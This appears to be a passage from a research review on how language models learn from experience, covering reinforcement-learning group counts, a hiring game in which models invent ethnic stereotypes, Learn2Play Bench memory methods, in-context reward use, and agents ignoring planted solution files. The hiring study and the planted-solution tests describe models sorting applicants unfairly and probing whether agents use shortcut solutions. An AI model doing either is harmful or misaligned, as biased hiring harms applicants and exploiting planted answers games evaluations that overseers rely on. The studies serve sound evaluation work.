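The count also explains why larger groups did worse on the same total number of attempts. With groups of 4 or 16, nine runs in ten learned to switch, but with groups of 256 only one in ten did. A run of 102,400 attempts contains only 400 groups of 256, and only about 20 of those groups face a changed lock. A run therefore averages at most about 20 successful groups, however often the hammer wins in them. Showing the model the same 400 problems eight times raised that limit to about 160, and all ten runs then learned to switch.

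More practice also helped the model learn to switch to the hammer. At one in 232 decisions, no run had succeeded at first, but 15 of 20 did when the researchers allowed four or eight times as many attempts. Nine of ten long runs succeeded, but when the researchers split the same budget into eight fresh starts, only three of ten sets included a success, because each restart threw away the progress that the model had made.

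The researchers repeated the main tests with twelve changes to the training method or the size of the model. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted the results better than the number of attempts or of distinct problems. But the number of successful groups a run needed varied, and some changes to the method doubled or tripled it. The largest model had only 85 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the researchers could not repeat the training on one with seven billion parameters because it did not play whole games reliably. A developer training a large model could estimate how many of its groups will contain a success, but should not expect 35 to be the right target.

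### Four equal groups of job applicants

A model with fixed weights can also form mistaken beliefs during a single conversation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city. For each vacancy, it chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented ethnic groups, and immediately learns whether the person it hired succeeded. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

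The jobs are of four types, depending on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rate high on both and janitors low on both. To measure how far a player sorted the groups into different types of job, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index,

SI = 2 − average of H, with H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j, and the average is over the four groups. If a player hires each group for only one type of job, H is 0 and the index is 2. If it spreads each group evenly over all four types, H is 2 and the index is 0. Even random hiring scores 0.25, because ten or so hires per group rarely come out perfectly even.

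| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

These figures come from the preprint. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that the version published in July 2026 covers 15 models and that o3 again stratified the most. The jobs a model gave each group tended to change from one repetition of the game to the next, so its preferences mostly did not come from the invented names or its training data.

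Newer and larger models stratified more than older and smaller ones from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which scored no higher than random hiring. A model that ignored the results of its hires would score the same, so Haiku's even hiring is not evidence of better judgement. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn more from past results and so have less reason to choose at random.

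### Repeating successes

The forager in the mushroom problem avoided what had hurt it, but failures are rare in the hiring game, so a model may instead keep repeating what has worked. A player can expect 36 of its 40 hires to succeed, whomever it chooses. If a model hires from one group for every job like doctor until someone fails, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten such hires succeed and it never tries another group.

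Bai (2022) describes how the same behaviour can give people false stereotypes even if they dislike no group. Someone who wants good results needs to find only one group that provides them, and doesn't need to learn accurately about the others. In the hiring game, all the groups are equally good, so sorting them doesn't lower the player's score, and the player can't raise its score by stopping.

When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, stratification fell, especially when models reasoned step by step before answering. We would expect this if the models had been repeating successes, since a player that keeps failing moves from group to group. But Llama 4 Maverick, answering directly, still scored 1.23. It kept sending the same groups to the same types of job even though about nine in ten of its hires failed. This looks more like copying its own earlier choices than learning from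 results.

Sorting the groups does have a drawback when they really differ. In another version of the game, each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 80 hires, the two models tested could name the best group for a type of job only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to early commitment, but the task was also hard. A player who gave each group five of the twenty jobs of each type, and named the group with the most successes, would be right only about 39% of the time.

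### What made the hiring more even

To encourage exploration, Wu and colleagues made the models' output more random by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which a model picks its words. This reliably reduced stratification in only one of four models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped a little. Asking the model to be fair, or describing fairness as a value of the model or of the city, helped in some cases.

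A bonus for diverse hiring worked much better. When the researchers added diversity to the models' objective, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below people with the same goal and below random hiring. This shows that the models could spread their hires when the objective called for it, but not that they had learned better from results, because a model can earn the bonus by rotating through the groups regardless of who succeeds. If each group is best at one type of job, as in the version with unequal groups, perfectly even hiring averages 33 successes in 40, compared with 36 for a player who knows the best matches.

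Information about individuals also helped. In a version about settling refugees in cities, providing each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Providing hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42, although they are of little use in predicting how well someone will settle. These results matter for real hiring because a model usually reads a whole application, not just the name of a group.

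Yildirim cites a survey in which more than 90% of companies used AI in recruiting, but that figure doesn't measure how many of these systems receive the results of their earlier recommendations. A system that never receives results cannot form a bias the way the game's models did. An employer may need months to find out whether a new employee is any good. By then the system may have screened many more applicants, and the result may depend on a manager or colleague as much as on the person hired. In the game, models could infer a nonexistent group difference from a handful of immediate, clear results. To measure how often this happens in recruitment, researchers would have to study systems that record how their recommendations turned out.

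### Notes from one game to the next

An agent that works on many tasks needs to carry its experience from one to the next. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 20 text games whose hidden rules often contradict common sense, so a model cannot do well just by recalling what it read in training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The model plays each game five times, or ten if the game is hard, and can use its experience from earlier rounds.

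Outcomes in these games do not vary by chance, so one failure is reliable evidence about the action that failed. But an agent can still apply the lesson too widely. In a game about making gems, after one combination of ingredients failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a rule against many others it had never tried, including one that would have worked.

This agent used EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions after each round. Li and colleagues compared it with five other ways of handling experience, all using the same model. The simplest way to keep experience is to put the complete record of earlier rounds into the prompt. Reflexion writes down lessons from each round, ReasoningBank collects reusable pieces of reasoning, and Agent Workflow Memory extracts sequences of steps from successful rounds only. The average scores below are on a common scale across the games,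 and improvement is the difference in score between the last few rounds and the first few.

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3: average score | Kimi K3: improvement | Opus 5: average score | Opus 5: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete records | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
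| Pieces of reasoning (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Successful workflows | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

For Kimi K3, complete records were best or joint best on both average score and improvement. EvoTest had the same average score but hardly improved, so it must have done comparatively well from the start. For Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest average score despite its failure of summarising in the gem game, where it produced an overbroad ban. ReasoningBank had the largest improvement, and complete records were slightly behind.

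According to Li and colleagues, complete records work better because the original evidence is still available when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. An agent that reads "these two ingredients failed together" can see that it has not tried a third, which it could not tell from "avoid these ingredients." A summary could avoid this problem by listing what the agent tried separately from what it inferred. Records of five or ten short games also fit easily into a prompt, whereas an agent that works for months would have to drop or condense some of its records.

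Keeping only successful workflows worked badly with both models. The list leaves out failures the agent could avoid and partly successful attempts it could improve, and it stays empty until the agent first succeeds.

Both models scored higher still in OpenCode, a program for coding agents that lets the model use files and run commands. Opus 5 averaged 53.8 there and improved by 21.3. In OpenCode, a model can choose when to look back at earlier results or check a plan by calculation. Because OpenCode changes several things at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better use of memory. But the surrounding software can change how well the same model appears to learn, so a test of a model alone may not predict how a product built on it will behave.

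Some agents lost even after learning a rule. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, but assigned them in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to sleep. Others found a strategy that partly worked and repeated it instead of looking for a better one. Agents tended to learn more slowly in the half of the games that changed their characters or layout between rounds while keeping the same rules.

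People's results suggest that more exploration can help. The best human player's highest scores averaged 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5. But over all rounds this player averaged only 53.5, compared with the agent's 61.0. People tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less, which would produce both higher peaks and more poor rounds. The comparison of highest scores is somewhat biased in people's favor, because Li and colleagues chose the best player by that same measure.

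### Whether models use the rewards

An agent may improve with experience by copying its earlier attempts, good or bad, rather than by learning from its rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, separated these explanations by varying the rewards shown to models alongside their earlier attempts. They used two sets of programming problems and a set of simulated science tasks. In one condition the rewards were true. In others they were missing, random, or reversed so that the worst attempts seemed best.

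All four versions outperformed a model that saw no earlier attempts, by similar amounts. Reversing the rewards slightly reduced performance on some tasks, so the rewards did affect the model. The researchers then gave six models a fixed set of earlier attempts at the programming problems. These attempts improved performance in 147 of 360 cases, but true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those 147, or about one in ten.

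The researchers also counted how often one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, wrote the same program again:

| What the model saw | Repeated the worst earlier attempt | Repeated the best earlier attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Earlier attempts with a reversed reward | 3.0% | 1.6% |

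True rewards moved the model towards the best attempt and away from the worst. But even when the worst attempt was shown with its low reward, the model was more than three times as likely to produce it as when it had never seen it. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, since seeing a failure made the model more likely to repeat it. A saved record of mistakes could therefore do harm if a model treats the mistakes as examples to follow.

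Copying could also explain part of the hiring results, particularly Llama 4 Maverick's. A model that repeated its earlier assignments regardless of their outcomes would also sort the groups into different jobs. Reversing or hiding the outcomes in the hiring game, as Kwon and colleagues did with programs, would show how much of the sorting depends on the outcomes.

Rewards may add unusually little on programming problems, because a model can often judge a program by reading it. In a game with unfamiliar rules, it cannot tell from general knowledge whether stealing lunch leads to promotion. Li and colleagues found that in such games Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max tested their ideas about the rules and revised them when the results disagreed, while GPT-5 Mini in one run kept choosing dishes by their place on the menu whatever the result. Kwon and colleagues' result is good evidence that improvement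 alone does not prove learning from reward. It is weaker evidence about how the strongest models learn, because they tested only small and medium-sized models, including GPT-5 Mini.

### Useful information that agents pass over

Language-model agents also sometimes fail to use information already shown to them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the agents' computer environments, for instance as a file named "solution" in the working folder. They measured how often the agents came across the solution and how often the agents opened or used it.

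On tasks in a command-line terminal, agents came across the solution in about 80% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was far wider on everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars. In 97.5% of attempts at these, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a help page that listed a command for returning the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%. Looking at the solution would have taken one step and, unlike tasting a mushroom, carried almost no risk.

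An agent might ignore a file containing a planted solution because using it would be cheating or because it looks like a trap, rather than because it lacks curiosity. But telling agents to explore the environment before acting also improved results on the original tasks, which contained no planted solutions, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. This suggests the agents had been missing ordinary useful information as well.

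More time to reason made agents much more likely to use the solution. On the terminal tasks, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of attempts with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. Agents with a dedicated file-editing tool as well as a command line completed more of the programming tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the agents went straight to the editing tool out of habit. Even with the settings most favourable to exploration, agents ignored the solution in most attempts.

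Training may be part of the cause. The researchers trained one copy of a model on successful attempts at varied terminal tasks, and another on successful attempts at only the email and calendar tasks. They then tested both copies on the email and calendar tasks with solutions planted. The specialised copy completed 44% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 35% for the broadly trained copy. But given ten attempts at each task, the specialised copy solved 66% at least once and the broadly trained copy solved 69%. The specialised copy used the planted solution in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for the broadly trained copy.

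Training on past successes made the agent's first attempt better and its later attempts less varied. A company whose agent gets only one try at each task would reasonably choose the specialised copy, but if it measured only first attempts, it would not see that the agent had stopped trying some approaches.
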